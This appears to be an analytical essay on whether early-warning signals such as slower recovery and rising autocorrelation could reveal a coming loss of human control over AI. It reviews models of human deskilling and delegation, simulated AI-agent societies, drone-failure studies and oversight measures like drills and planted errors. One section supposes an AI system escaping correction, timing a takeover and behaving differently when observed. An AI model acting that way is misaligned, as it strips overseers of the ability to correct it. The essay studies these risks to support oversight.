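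Borio and Lowe's *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002) tested the gap on banking crises in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999. With an alarm set at 4 percentage points, the gap signalled nearly 80 percent of crises a year ahead and gave false alarms about 18 percent of the time. If a crisis began in three of every 100 country-years, the gap would correctly signal about 2.4 of the three and raise about 17 false alarms in the other 97. Only about one alarm in eight would be right. Some false alarms would just be early, because lending booms can last for years.

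Borio and Drehmann tested an extended version on the crisis that began in 2007, in *Assessing the risk of banking crises – revisited* (2009). Combined with property prices, the gap gave warning in the United States, but domestic data could not reveal the danger to German and Swiss banks, which lost heavily on foreign investments. The gap is also hard to measure in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the most recent values of a trend are hard to estimate until more data arrive.

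Despite these errors, regulators adopted the gap in 2010 as a guide to how much capital banks should hold against losses. Under the guide, banks would start to hold extra capital once the gap passes 2 percentage points, and the extra amount would reach its maximum, 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. Holding extra capital because of a false alarm costs money, but far less than closing the banks would. Regulators can also work out what to do from the mechanism, whereas a rise in autocorrelation does not show which part of a system is weakening.

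### When people act on a warning

A warning that people trust can change the event it forecasts. Diks and colleagues suggest that news of an approaching crisis might make traders panic and bring the crisis on sooner. Something like this happened to the British bank Northern Rock, which was already short of funding when the BBC reported in September 2007 that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The news set off a run, and depositors queued to withdraw their money until the government guaranteed it.

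A warning can also prompt action that prevents the crisis. In early 2016, China's credit gap was about 30 percentage points, three times the level at which the guide calls for the full extra capital. China had no systemic banking crisis over the next three years. The warning may have been a false alarm, but the Chinese authorities tightened control of lending during that time, so it may also have been correct and the tightening may have prevented a crisis.

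The record of a public indicator can therefore understate or overstate its usefulness. Suppose it gives 100 warnings, 60 of which would be followed by a crisis if nobody acted. If regulators respond and prevent half of those crises, only 30 warnings will look correct, even though the indicator helped prevent the other 30 crises. If regulators prevent none, and panic over the warnings causes crises after 20 of the other 40, then 80 warnings will look correct, including the 20 that caused crises.

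This is not a good reason to discount the poor record of critical slowing down in markets. The researchers calculated their indicators years after most of the crashes they studied, so traders in 1929 or 1987 could not have reacted to them. Traders may still have responded to the same growing instability in other ways, but nobody has shown that their responses hid a slowing that would otherwise have appeared.

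Whether a warning calms or worsens a crisis depends largely on what its recipients gain by acting. A depositor who hears that a bank is in trouble is safest withdrawing before everyone else, which weakens the bank, while a regulator who raises capital requirements early strengthens it. The institution being monitored may also respond by improving the measured figure without reducing the risk. For example, a benefits agency judged on how quickly it corrects its AI system's errors could keep that figure steady by logging only the errors that are easy to fix.

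## Does human control over AI have a tipping point?

The first two premises of the argument for an early warning are that human control has a tipping point and that society approaches it slowly. Support for these premises comes mostly from models, including two from 2026 that are explicit enough to check. Both models assume that people get worse at a task when they stop doing it, and that they delegate more of it when AI does it better than they do. These assumptions are uncontroversial, and together they can create two stable states, one in which people stay skilled and delegate little, and one in which they delegate everything and have lost the skill.

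### Capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track human capability H and delegation D, which both run from 0 to 1. The outside pressure is K, the capability of AI. If everyone delegates to the same extent, their equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only on the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, and they forget at a rate β on the tasks they delegate. Learning builds on what they already know and slows as they approach mastery at H = 1. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no capability start learning again. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people (K > H), at a speed set by γ. The δ term represents social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

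If K is below 1, the system has two stable states, autonomous (H = 1, D = 0) and dependent (H = 0, D = 1). A boundary separates their basins of attraction, as in the model lake. As K rises, the boundary moves closer to the autonomous state. At K = 1 the boundary reaches the autonomous state, which stops being stable.

Park and colleagues nevertheless put the critical threshold at about K = 0.85. That figure comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and an AI that can handle 70 percent of tasks. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10 percent of their work. Their average capability ends above 0.8 if K is below 0.8, but it ends at 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90 and 0.05 when K is 0.95. The threshold is the value of K at which final capability falls most steeply as K rises. It moved between about 0.82 and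 0.92 when they varied the other settings.

The autonomous state still exists at 0.85, so that value is not a tipping point in the sense used here. According to the paper's supplement, people who start with H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 keep nearly all their capability at every K below 1. The simulated people do worse because they start nearer the boundary and random variation pushes some of them across it. When the equations include neither random variation nor a limit on which tasks AI can do, people who start at H = 0.8 and D = 0.1 become dependent once K exceeds about 0.75. The threshold therefore depends on how skilled and reliant people are when capable AI arrives.

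Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their own equation gives a milder result. With their baseline values, people who delegate everything lose half their capability in about 23 units of time. People who have lost all of it and then stop using AI get back to H = 0.5 in about 92 units. Relearning is slow, but the continued availability of AI is a greater obstacle to recovery. Anyone whose capability is still well below K has a reason to delegate again, so a short ban would not restore autonomy.

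### What a monitor would see

Suppose people are in the autonomous state and delegation jumps a little, perhaps because a company offers a free trial of a new AI system. In these equations the surge fades at the rate

λ = γ(1 − K)

The recovery time, 1/λ, is how long the surge takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its initial size. The table shows the recovery time and the lag-1 autocorrelation a monitor would find at three levels of AI capability. These figures are calculations from the paper's equations, baseline values and noise levels, not results the paper reports. They assume small shocks and ignore the limits at 0 and 1.

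| AI capability K | Recovery time of delegation | The same, with γ = 0.5 | Autocorrelation of delegation | Autocorrelation of skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2/γ | 4 steps | 0.78 | 0.951 |
| 0.85 | 6.7/γ | 13 steps | 0.93 | 0.952 |
| 0.95 | 20/γ | 40 steps | 0.98 | 0.956 |

Delegation recovers more slowly from disturbances as K approaches the threshold at 1, as the theory of early warning requires. The slowing starts earlier than in the lake because the recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance, 1 − K, rather than to the square root of the distance, as it does in the lake.

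Skill recovers at its own rate, α(1 + ε) or about 0.05, however capable the AI is, so its recovery hardly slows. Park and colleagues suggest watching for slowing in measures of skill, but their own equations imply that a monitor would have to look for it in delegation instead.

Even there, the warning may come too late. At K = 0.85, where capability collapses fastest in the simulation, delegation still recovers at 30 percent of its rate at K = 0.5. Random shocks carry people across the boundary while λ is still well above zero, as in the noise-induced shifts described earlier. With 100 measurements at each level, the rise in autocorrelation from 0.78 to 0.93 is only about twice its random error, and a whole run lasts only 200 steps.

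### A boundary that falls as AI improves

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces many similar tasks. The learner has skill θ and delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI with skill θₐ:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The squared terms measure expected error. A learner with skill 0.6 has an expected error of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for an AI with skill 0.8, so this learner delegates more and more. Δ is how fast unused skill decays relative to how fast practice builds it, and κ is how quickly the learner adjusts.

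Huang and Vishnoi prove that there are again two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and full delegation. A single curve separates their basins. A learner who delegates more than the curve allows at a given skill ends up dependent, and one who delegates less ends up skilled. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the limit is

p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

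They also prove that the curve never rises as AI improves, so better AI makes the skilled basin smaller.

Near the skilled state, a small increase in reliance fades at the rate κ(1 − θₐ)². The paper's proof swaps the rates of the two stable states, but its general formula gives the rate given here. The next table is also calculated from the published equations, with κ = 3 and Δ = 2.

| AI skill θₐ | Recovery rate of reliance | Recovery time | Delegation limit for someone as skilled as the AI |
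| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 33 | 5% |

Recovery slows much more in this model than in the first one. When θₐ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it covers four fifths of the remaining distance to 1, and the recovery rate falls to 4 percent of its value at 0.5. The same change would leave 20 percent in the model of Park and colleagues and 45 percent in the simple lake-type equation. Reliance on AI would therefore be easier to monitor than a lake if it really worked like this.

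But the boundary can also move past a learner who shows no sign of trouble. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20 percent of tasks is on the safe side of it when the AI's skill is also 0.5, because the limit is then 33 percent. If a company releases an AI with a skill of 0.9, the limit for the same learner drops below 5 percent. The learner's skill and reliance have not changed yet, and the skilled state is still stable, with a recovery rate of 0.03. But the learner is now heading for dependence, and no record of past recoveries could have predicted it.

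In this model too, the recovery time of skill is the wrong thing to measure, because slow recovery is normal near full skill and is not by itself a warning sign. With no delegation, a learner close to full skill improves more and more slowly. Halving a gap of 0.1 from full skill takes about 10 units of time and halving a gap of 0.01 takes about 100, however good the AI is.

Output figures could also be misleading. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse than the same learner would have without it, even if the AI helps at first. But the difference may be small. With θₐ = 0.9, people in the dependent state have no skill left but an expected error of only 0.01. An office in that state would do excellently on every measure of its work, so its managers would have no reason to investigate.

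### What the data support

The feedback in both models is plausible, but the data test very little of it. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β in four domains:

| Domain | Evidence | Estimated forgetting rate β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | Students scored 17% lower on unassisted exams after four sessions with GPT-4 | 0.047 per session |
| Medicine | 19 endoscopists detected 21% fewer adenomas (precancerous growths), in relative terms, after 12 weeks with AI | 0.02 per week |
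| Navigation | Use of satellite navigation correlated with declining spatial memory over three years (r = −0.68), read as a 30% decline | 0.01 per month |
| Aviation | 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tasks after long use of autopilots | 0.002 per month |

Each estimate fits one number to one observation, so any steadily falling curve would have fit too. The last two also rely on loose interpretations of the data. A correlation of −0.68 does not translate into a 30 percent loss, and 38 percent of pilots failing a test does not mean that pilots lost 38 percent of their ability. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

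The main test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-old students, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 scores with three parameters. Fitting a separate straight line for each country accounted for more, 98.1 percent, but needed 30 parameters. The three-parameter model did best on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

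That is a respectable fit, but it doesn't test for a tipping point, which comes from the feedback between the two equations. Park and colleagues fitted only the first equation and used data on internet use for delegation, so the fit leaves that feedback out. Internet use is also a poor measure of delegation. If a country's internet use stays at 97 percent, Sweden's level in 2022, mathematical ability eventually falls to almost nothing under the fitted equation.

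Other changes could explain the decline in scores. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. About 60 percent of the drop therefore came in the interval that included the pandemic. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began earlier and was steeper where more people used the internet, but they accept that these data cannot establish a cause.

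Measuring AI capability is another weak point. Park and colleagues divided AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio, K, was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, which would mean that AI crossed the threshold in March 2023. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Human skill has not visibly collapsed since, although their model allows for a delay. A more likely problem is that exams test only a small part of most jobs, so an AI can match experts on them long before employers have reason to delegate everything to it.

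The largest gap is between individual skill and institutional control. Control depends on skill, but also on authority, access and an alternative, and neither model includes those three. If all the caseworkers in a benefits agency forget how to assess claims, the agency can still correct or replace its AI system as long as it keeps a small trained team and a contract that lets it change suppliers. Another agency might have skilled caseworkers but no legal right to override the system.

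### A steady slide

The tipping point in both models depends on people choosing how much to delegate by comparing themselves with the AI. Huang and Vishnoi show what happens if the share is fixed instead, for example by a manager's quota. There is then only one stable level of skill:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.67 if the learner delegates 20 percent of tasks, at 0.33 for 50 percent and at 0.11 for 80 percent. Skill declines smoothly as delegation increases and recovers if delegation is reduced. If budgets and competition determine how much an office delegates, and staff skill has little influence, this version may be closer to reality, and people would lose control gradually.

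Recovery would slow down all the same. In the version with fixed delegation, a disturbance to skill fades at the rate

λ = (1 − p)Δp / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2 this is 0.33 at 50 percent delegation, 0.18 at 80 percent and 0.05 at 95 percent, so autocorrelation would rise from 0.72 to 0.84 and then 0.95. A monitor would see the standard warning sign with no tipping point ahead, as in the smooth declines that Kéfi and colleagues simulated. There would still be good reason to worry, since skill at 95 percent delegation is below 0.03, but a direct test of skill would reveal that more easily than a trend in autocorrelation.

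An institution could also lose capability gradually even if each of its members had a tipping point, because people differ in skill and in how much they delegate and so would cross the boundary at different times. In a similar result, Park and colleagues' equations, which treat everyone as identical, predicted 46 to 152 percent more loss of capability than their simulation of varied individuals, because some of the simulated people delegated little and kept their skills.

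Retraining on other tasks might slow the decline. In an extension with two skills, Park and colleagues let people spend the time they saved on one skill practising the other. Total capability rose slightly above its starting level, but only as long as AI was weak at the second skill.

### Resistance

People might fight AI as well as adapt to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, because the only feedback in them makes the danger worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička considers this unlikely given history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in the film industry and went on strike.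 The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

In Jedlička's account, people respond to what they expect AI to do, and their response can change AI's course before the expected event happens. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, which might stop AI development, redirect it or fail. Supporters whose income depends on AI could form a bloc against those who have lost work to it, and the United States, China and the European Union could end up on different paths.

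The model of Huang and Vishnoi shows how much resistance could matter. They add a fixed cost c to delegation, meant as a way for people to take account of the long-term value of their own skill. It could equally represent union agreements, regulation or angry customers. Reliance then returns to the skilled state at the rate

λ = κ[(1 − θₐ)² + c]

With κ = 3 and θₐ = 0.9, a cost of 0.24 raises the rate from 0.03 back to 0.75, the same rate as for an AI with a skill of 0.5. With any cost above zero, the skilled state remains stable even at θₐ = 1. Lasting resistance would therefore remove the tipping point at which that state loses stability, although someone who already delegated heavily could still end up dependent.

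The main disagreement is over whether resistance would last. If people owe their influence largely to being needed, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a strike achieves less once AI can do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. If resistance became less effective as delegation grew, the balancing feedback would weaken just when people needed it, and the tipping point could return. Resistance probably has the best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

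Resistance makes the signals harder to interpret. As long as it works, people recover quickly from each increase in delegation and no slowing appears. If it builds up unnoticed, it may erupt suddenly and restore human control. Jedlička notes that even participants often fail to foresee revolutions, and allows that a gradual scenario could last a long time before unrest interrupts it. A monitor could not tell from slower recovery whether human control would be lost or restored. However, a country that adopted AI slowly could serve as a comparison for one that adopted it fast, as the second lake did for Peter Lake.

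### Sudden loss through a single system

People could also lose control because one AI system escapes correction. Jedlička accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public thinks or does. A company could correct every routine error within a day until its AI system acted against it, so a chart of correction times would stay flat and give no warning.

This resembles a single large shock that pushes a lake out of its stable state, except that the AI system causing the shock might choose when to cause it. Useful evidence would instead include which permissions the system holds, whether it behaves differently when observed, and whether a shutdown works when someone tries it.

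### Slowing in simulated societies of AI agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in groups of AI systems. In *Human Values Matter*, they simulated small communities of agents run by language models, mainly GPT-4o. Each day, every agent chose one of three factories to work in and received a share of what it produced. Agents could also explore, send messages, give resources away, attack one another or add new members. The simulation removed any agent that could not cover its daily needs.

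The researchers used prompts to strengthen or suppress particular values in the agents. They estimated the population level at which the community was stable and the lower level below which it tended to collapse. The distance between these levels is the width of the basin on the side toward collapse. They also measured the lag-1 autocorrelation of the population in communities that did not collapse when half of the agents were prompted to reject the value being tested.

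| Condition | Distance to the collapse level (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Agents reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| No change to values | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Agents reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but the differences between the first three conditions are small. An autocorrelation of 0.985 would have a random error of about 0.002 even if all 5,320 pairs of measurements in each condition were independent. Successive days in one simulation are not independent, so the error is larger and 0.989 is hard to distinguish from 0.985. The autocorrelations in the first three conditions also imply recovery times of roughly 65 to 140 days, but the simulations lasted at most 100 days. Zhang and colleagues measured deviations from the average population without removing a trend, so steady growth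 or decline could account for part of the autocorrelation.

The comparison is also between different communities, not between earlier and later stages of one community as it neared collapse. It supports the idea that groups of AI agents can have two stable states and that the more fragile groups recover more slowly, but it does not show that anyone could have used slower recovery to predict a collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe their use of these concepts as an empirical diagnosis, not a proof, and caution that the exact thresholds depend on the language model.

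The experiment bears only indirectly on human control because no humans took part. It measured how many agents survived, and people may no longer be able to steer a thriving community of agents. Quick recovery could even be a bad sign, for example if an AI-run agency returned to its old course within hours of every disturbance, including a minister's instruction to change course. Anyone monitoring human control would need to distinguish disturbances that people want the system to resist from corrections they want it to accept.

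### Is the approach slow enough?

The AI capability scores (K) from Park and colleagues can be used to roughly check the second premise, that the approach to the tipping point is slow. K rose from 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.94 for GPT-4o in May 2024, closing more than half of the remaining distance to K = 1 in 14 months.

In these equations, a surge in delegation takes 7/γ to fade at K = 0.86 and 17/γ at K = 0.94. If γ is 1 per month, that is 7 months at the start of the period and 17 months at the end. If a monitor had begun timing a recovery in March 2023, the system would have changed before the result was clear.

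To respond ten times faster than K changed over those 14 months, delegation would have had to recover within about six weeks. A factor of ten is roughly the minimum in the simulations by Clarke and colleagues. Since the recovery time is 10/γ at K = 0.9, this requires a γ of about 7 per month, which means that people reconsider how much they delegate every few days. Someone choosing whether to use a chatbot might do so, but a ministry that has to renegotiate a contract and retrain its staff could not.

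These numbers depend on the same doubtful scores that put the threshold in 2023. The risk to an institution also depends on the AI it uses, which may improve more slowly than the best available. Slow adoption helps only if the institution can still correct its mistakes quickly. An agency that takes ten years to hand over its work and five years to reverse a bad decision is in much the same position as a company that takes two years to hand over its work and one year to reverse a bad decision.

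## What would have to be measured: from damaged drones to human supervisors

In both models of delegation, the slowing appeared in people's reliance on AI but barely in their skill. Premise 3, that the slowing shows up in something measurable, therefore depends on what people choose to measure. The best evidence on what to measure comes from automatically controlled aircraft.

### Drones with damaged propellers

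Van Beers and colleagues cut the tips off the propeller blades of a four-rotor drone and let its software fly it. The software tracks the drone's motion and keeps adjusting the speed of each rotor. It consistently lost control when one propeller was about 30 percent damaged, and the drone shot upwards with its rotor speeds swinging wildly. At 15 percent damage, it lost control only occasionally, in demanding conditions.

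The researchers then collected 247 flights of about a minute each, with damage of 0, 10 or 15 percent. The drone hovered or followed a course, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They removed the slow trend from the rotor speeds, calculated lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds, and took the median for each rotor in each flight. The median from a flight with 10 percent damage was higher than one from an undamaged flight 59 percent of the time, rising to 76 percent of the time at 15 percent damage. If damage made no difference, both figures would be 50 percent.

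At 10 percent damage, the drone followed almost the same path as an undamaged one, so a spectator would not have noticed the damage. The rotor speeds contained a signal, but it was too weak for an alarm based on one reading. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width and an operator sets the alarm at a level that 5 percent of undamaged readings exceed, it would go off for only about 9 percent of readings at 10 percent damage and 26 percent at 15 percent. Combining several readings would improve detection, especially since most of the rise came from the damaged rotor and the researchers had pooled all four.

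In a follow-up study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast when drones would lose control, using flight data from four drones that included 91 actual losses of control. Autocorrelation alone raised too many false alarms. They got better results by comparing recent readings with a reference set from normal flight and with the values expected at loss of control. Their forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds ahead, long enough for a flight computer to respond. They excluded collisions and sudden catastrophic faults because these have no gradual lead-up.

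### A pole balanced on a cart

Real drones differ in many ways at once, so in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) also simulated a simpler system, in which software keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart back and forth. They raised the toppling force in steps, ran 100 simulations at each step, and measured the autocorrelation of the pushes.

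| Toppling force (normal = 1) | Average error in the pole's angle (radians) | Autocorrelation of the pushes | Runs in which the pole fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.544 | Not reported | 98% |

When the toppling force doubled from its normal value, autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79, but the pole's average error hardly changed and was still smaller than at half the normal force. Someone judging the software by how straight it kept the pole would have seen no warning until the force reached 2.5, when the error was more than four times its normal size.

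Another version of the simulation is closer to human supervision. The researchers made the cart lighter, so the cart and pole moved faster, but they left the software's update rate and the motor's delay unchanged. Autocorrelation rose from 0.70 with a 3-kilogram cart to 0.75 at 1 kilogram and 0.79 at 0.2 kilograms. At 0.1 kilograms the pole fell in every run, after 0.6 seconds on average, although the software could still balance it if its measurements contained no random errors. An office could become fragile in a similar way if its AI system worked ever faster while its reviewers kept their old pace, running smoothly only until an ordinary mistake occurred.

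### What the engineers could not measure

The drone study has limits that would also apply to institutions. Van Beers and colleagues point out that the indicator shows neither how close the loss of control is nor what is causing it. The method also needs a baseline from a time when the system was healthy. If the system was already fragile when monitoring began, it might fail before the readings changed much. This is a practical problem for organisations that have already delegated a lot of work to AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026. Anthropic can measure how its engineers corrected errors before then only if it kept the records.

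A test under easy conditions can also miss a weakness. In the 2026 study's real flights, a drone that had lost about 14.5 percent of the thrust from one rotor gave the same readings as a healthy one while hovering, and differed only when it flew figures of eight. At a loss of 21.5 percent, three of five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash, and the drone repeatedly shot upwards in the other two.

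Finally, the method needs a variable that carries information about stability, and finding one is still an unsolved problem for many real systems. Van Beers and colleagues recommend looking at how the controller acts on the system. A drone's rotor speeds contain the software's corrections, while its path contains only the errors that the software failed to prevent.

### When people are the controller

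When people supervise an AI system, they do the job that the flight software does in the drone. The benefits agency's punctual payments correspond to the drone's path, and the caseworkers' overrides, corrections and switch-offs correspond to its rotor speeds. Monitoring should therefore track how much the caseworkers have to intervene, because the payments could stay punctual until control was lost.

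Models that combine people with a fishery, forest or grassland support this choice. Global Tipping Points, a research project on abrupt changes in nature and society, cites modelling studies in which only the social data gave reliable warnings, including the share of people who support conservation and fishers' catch for a given effort. A likely reason is that people react to a shrinking stock and so hold it steady for a while, much as the software holds a damaged drone on course.

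Real social data are messier than these models. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the example of Twitter posts, whose autocorrelation can rise simply because a holiday or other known event is approaching. Overrides in a benefits agency would cluster in the same way when the rules change at the start of a tax year. To allow for this, an analyst would need several years of data showing what is normal for that time of year.

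Unlike flight software, people can decide to stop correcting. Caseworkers can approve every AI decision without reading it. Corrections would then disappear from the record without first becoming slower, and the record would look the same as if the AI system had stopped making mistakes. The most useful measures of human control therefore involve a deliberate test.

### Time to return to human operation

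The simplest test is for managers to switch off the AI system in one regional office of the benefits agency for two weeks and record how long the caseworkers take to return to normal output. Suppose output drops to 20 percent of normal and the shortfall then halves every day, which is a recovery rate of 0.69 per day. If the shortfall halves only every three days in a drill a year later, the rate has fallen to 0.23 per day.

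Output might instead level off at 60 percent of normal and stay there. That would mean the office has too few trained people, which managers could have learned by counting them.

Drills require far less data than autocorrelation does. If recovery times in drills under the same conditions vary by about 30 percent, five early drills and five later ones would be enough to detect a rise in the average from two days to three, because the rise would be about twice its random error. With one drill a month in different offices, this would take ten months, compared with more than sixteen years to detect a halved recovery rate from monthly figures.

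Records of unplanned outages are often misleading as a substitute for drills, because they may not show how long staff would need to take over. If the supplier restores the service after 40 minutes but the staff would have needed three hours, the log records only the supplier's 40-minute recovery time.

Results also depend on how busy the office is and whether the staff knew about the drill beforehand. The hovering drone is a reason to hold some drills in difficult weeks, such as just after the benefit rules have changed. Drills also help caseworkers keep their skills through practice, so offices with regular drills will recover faster than offices without them, and their results can't be applied to the rest of the agency.

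AI companies have begun to publish related measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such companies report how well they can oversee and intervene in the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. It includes a first snapshot from inside Anthropic. Repeating the same measurement under fixed conditions could reveal slowing, which a single snapshot cannot do.

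### Time to correct a discovered error

Many organisations already log errors and corrections. Software teams, for example, usually record the time of each fault report and its fix. Slowing would appear as a longer delay between the two, or as a backlog that takes longer to clear after a week with many faults.

A review queue shows how this could happen. Suppose an office's reviewers can check 100 pieces of AI work a day. If 80 arrive each day, the reviewers have room for 20 more, so they clear a surge of 100 extra pieces in five days. If 95 arrive each day, the same surge takes 20 days to clear, and if 99 arrive, it takes 100 days. If more than 100 arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing.

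This is real slowing before a real threshold, but the change doesn't persist as Abrams and colleagues require of a tipping point, because the backlog starts to shrink once arrivals fall below 100. Managers also don't need autocorrelation to detect the approaching threshold, since they can compare arrivals with capacity. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so a queue like this may already exist there.

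A company can also clear its backlog overnight by checking less carefully or by handing the reviews to another AI system. Measured recovery would then improve just as people gave up some of their control. Similarly, if AI agents find and fix most errors themselves, errors will disappear faster, but nobody will learn how long people would have needed to fix them.

The average time to correct an error can hide delays in fixing the most serious ones. Suppose 98 of 100 errors are routine slips that take a day to fix, and two are badly designed rules that take ten days each. The average is 1.18 days. If new tools halve the time for routine slips but the two bad rules take 30 days each, the average falls to 1.09 days. The agency would report an improvement even though its most serious errors take three times as long to fix.

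A better measure would cover only cases in which people change something that the AI system would otherwise keep doing, such as how it weighs medical evidence in disability claims. There may be only a few such cases a year. Timing also starts only when someone discovers the error, so if staff stop noticing a certain kind of error, it no longer appears in the record.

### Overrides and reversals

Staff override an AI system when they reject what it proposes and reverse it when they undo what it has done. Overrides and reversals are the nearest human equivalent to the drone's rotor speeds. Their frequency is ambiguous, however, because if overrides fall from 5 percent of decisions to 1 percent, the system may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking its proposals.

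The length of a surge in overrides is more informative. After a new version of the system arrives, staff might reject many of its proposals until the supplier fixes the worst faults. If similar surges take two weeks to fade in one year and six weeks in the next, correction has probably slowed. But the surges in the first year might have faded quickly because staff were getting used to the faults, which would be a bad sign.

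*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, contains some data on how closely people supervise the agent. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes within three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause, and Anthropic infers that existing models could work with more autonomy than they do in practice. Experienced users also more often let the agent proceed without asking them to approve each step.

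This may mean that people are giving up control, but a user who no longer approves each step may still watch the work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Approval rates don't measure whether users are paying attention. Longer sessions also don't show whether users can still undo an hour of an agent's work as easily as they once undid five minutes of it.

Overrides also become harder to analyse as AI improves, because there are fewer of them. Suppose an office records 20 a day on average and the underlying rate drifts up and down by 20 percent, or 4 a day. Chance alone makes the counts vary by about 4.5 a day, which is more than the drift. If the underlying rate has an autocorrelation of 0.6, the autocorrelation of the counts will be only about 0.27. Now suppose overrides fall to five a day while recovery slows so much that the underlying rate's autocorrelation rises to 0.9. The autocorrelation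 of the counts, which is the warning indicator, will fall to about 0.15 even though recovery has slowed.

Managers could partly solve this problem by planting known errors in the AI system's output. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50 planted errors this year and 30 out of 50 next year, they have become less attentive, whatever the system's own error rate. But reviewers may still miss a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

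### Switching back and forth

An organisation might alternate between human and automated operation before automation becomes permanent, which would resemble flickering. On most days people would decide either nearly all claims or hardly any, so a histogram of the share they decide each day would have two peaks. The automated periods would grow longer over the years.

Suppose caseworkers take over from the AI system for ten weeks in the first year, four weeks in the second and one week in the third. The system may have become more reliable, or the caseworkers may have become unable to do its job. To find out which, a monitor would have to record why each period of human operation ended. There is little reason to worry if the supplier had fixed a fault, but if the caseworkers could not keep up, human operation is becoming harder to sustain.

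Night shifts, budget cycles and planned drills can produce the same two peaks, and an office usually switches because a manager decides to, not because of a random shock. Those decisions may still be worth recording. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* stated that people at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. A useful first step would be a public log of any pauses and the reason each one ended.

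### Measuring how much people have delegated

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies. For the economy, they suggest tracking the AI share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content people still create and how common close relationships between humans and AI are. For politics, they suggest tracking the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough measure of whether people can understand it.

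Almost all of these measure the level of delegation or dependence, not how quickly people can correct a mistake. The main exception is how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. Researchers could turn that into a recovery time by measuring how long a court ruling or a change of government takes to alter what an agency does. But such events are rare, and no two are alike.

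Levels are easy to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. If it fell to 40 percent, everyone could see the change without calculating an autocorrelation. Levels would also reveal a gradual loss of influence that involved no tipping point. However, Kulveit and colleagues concede that few external reference points exist for judging how well a society still serves human interests.

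The level of delegation alone cannot show whether people could take the work back, because that also depends on whether they still have a trained team and the right to change suppliers. Measuring delegation and running drills therefore complement each other, but an agency that can afford only one should probably choose drills.

AI companies mostly publish levels. In September 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's statement that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, covers agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

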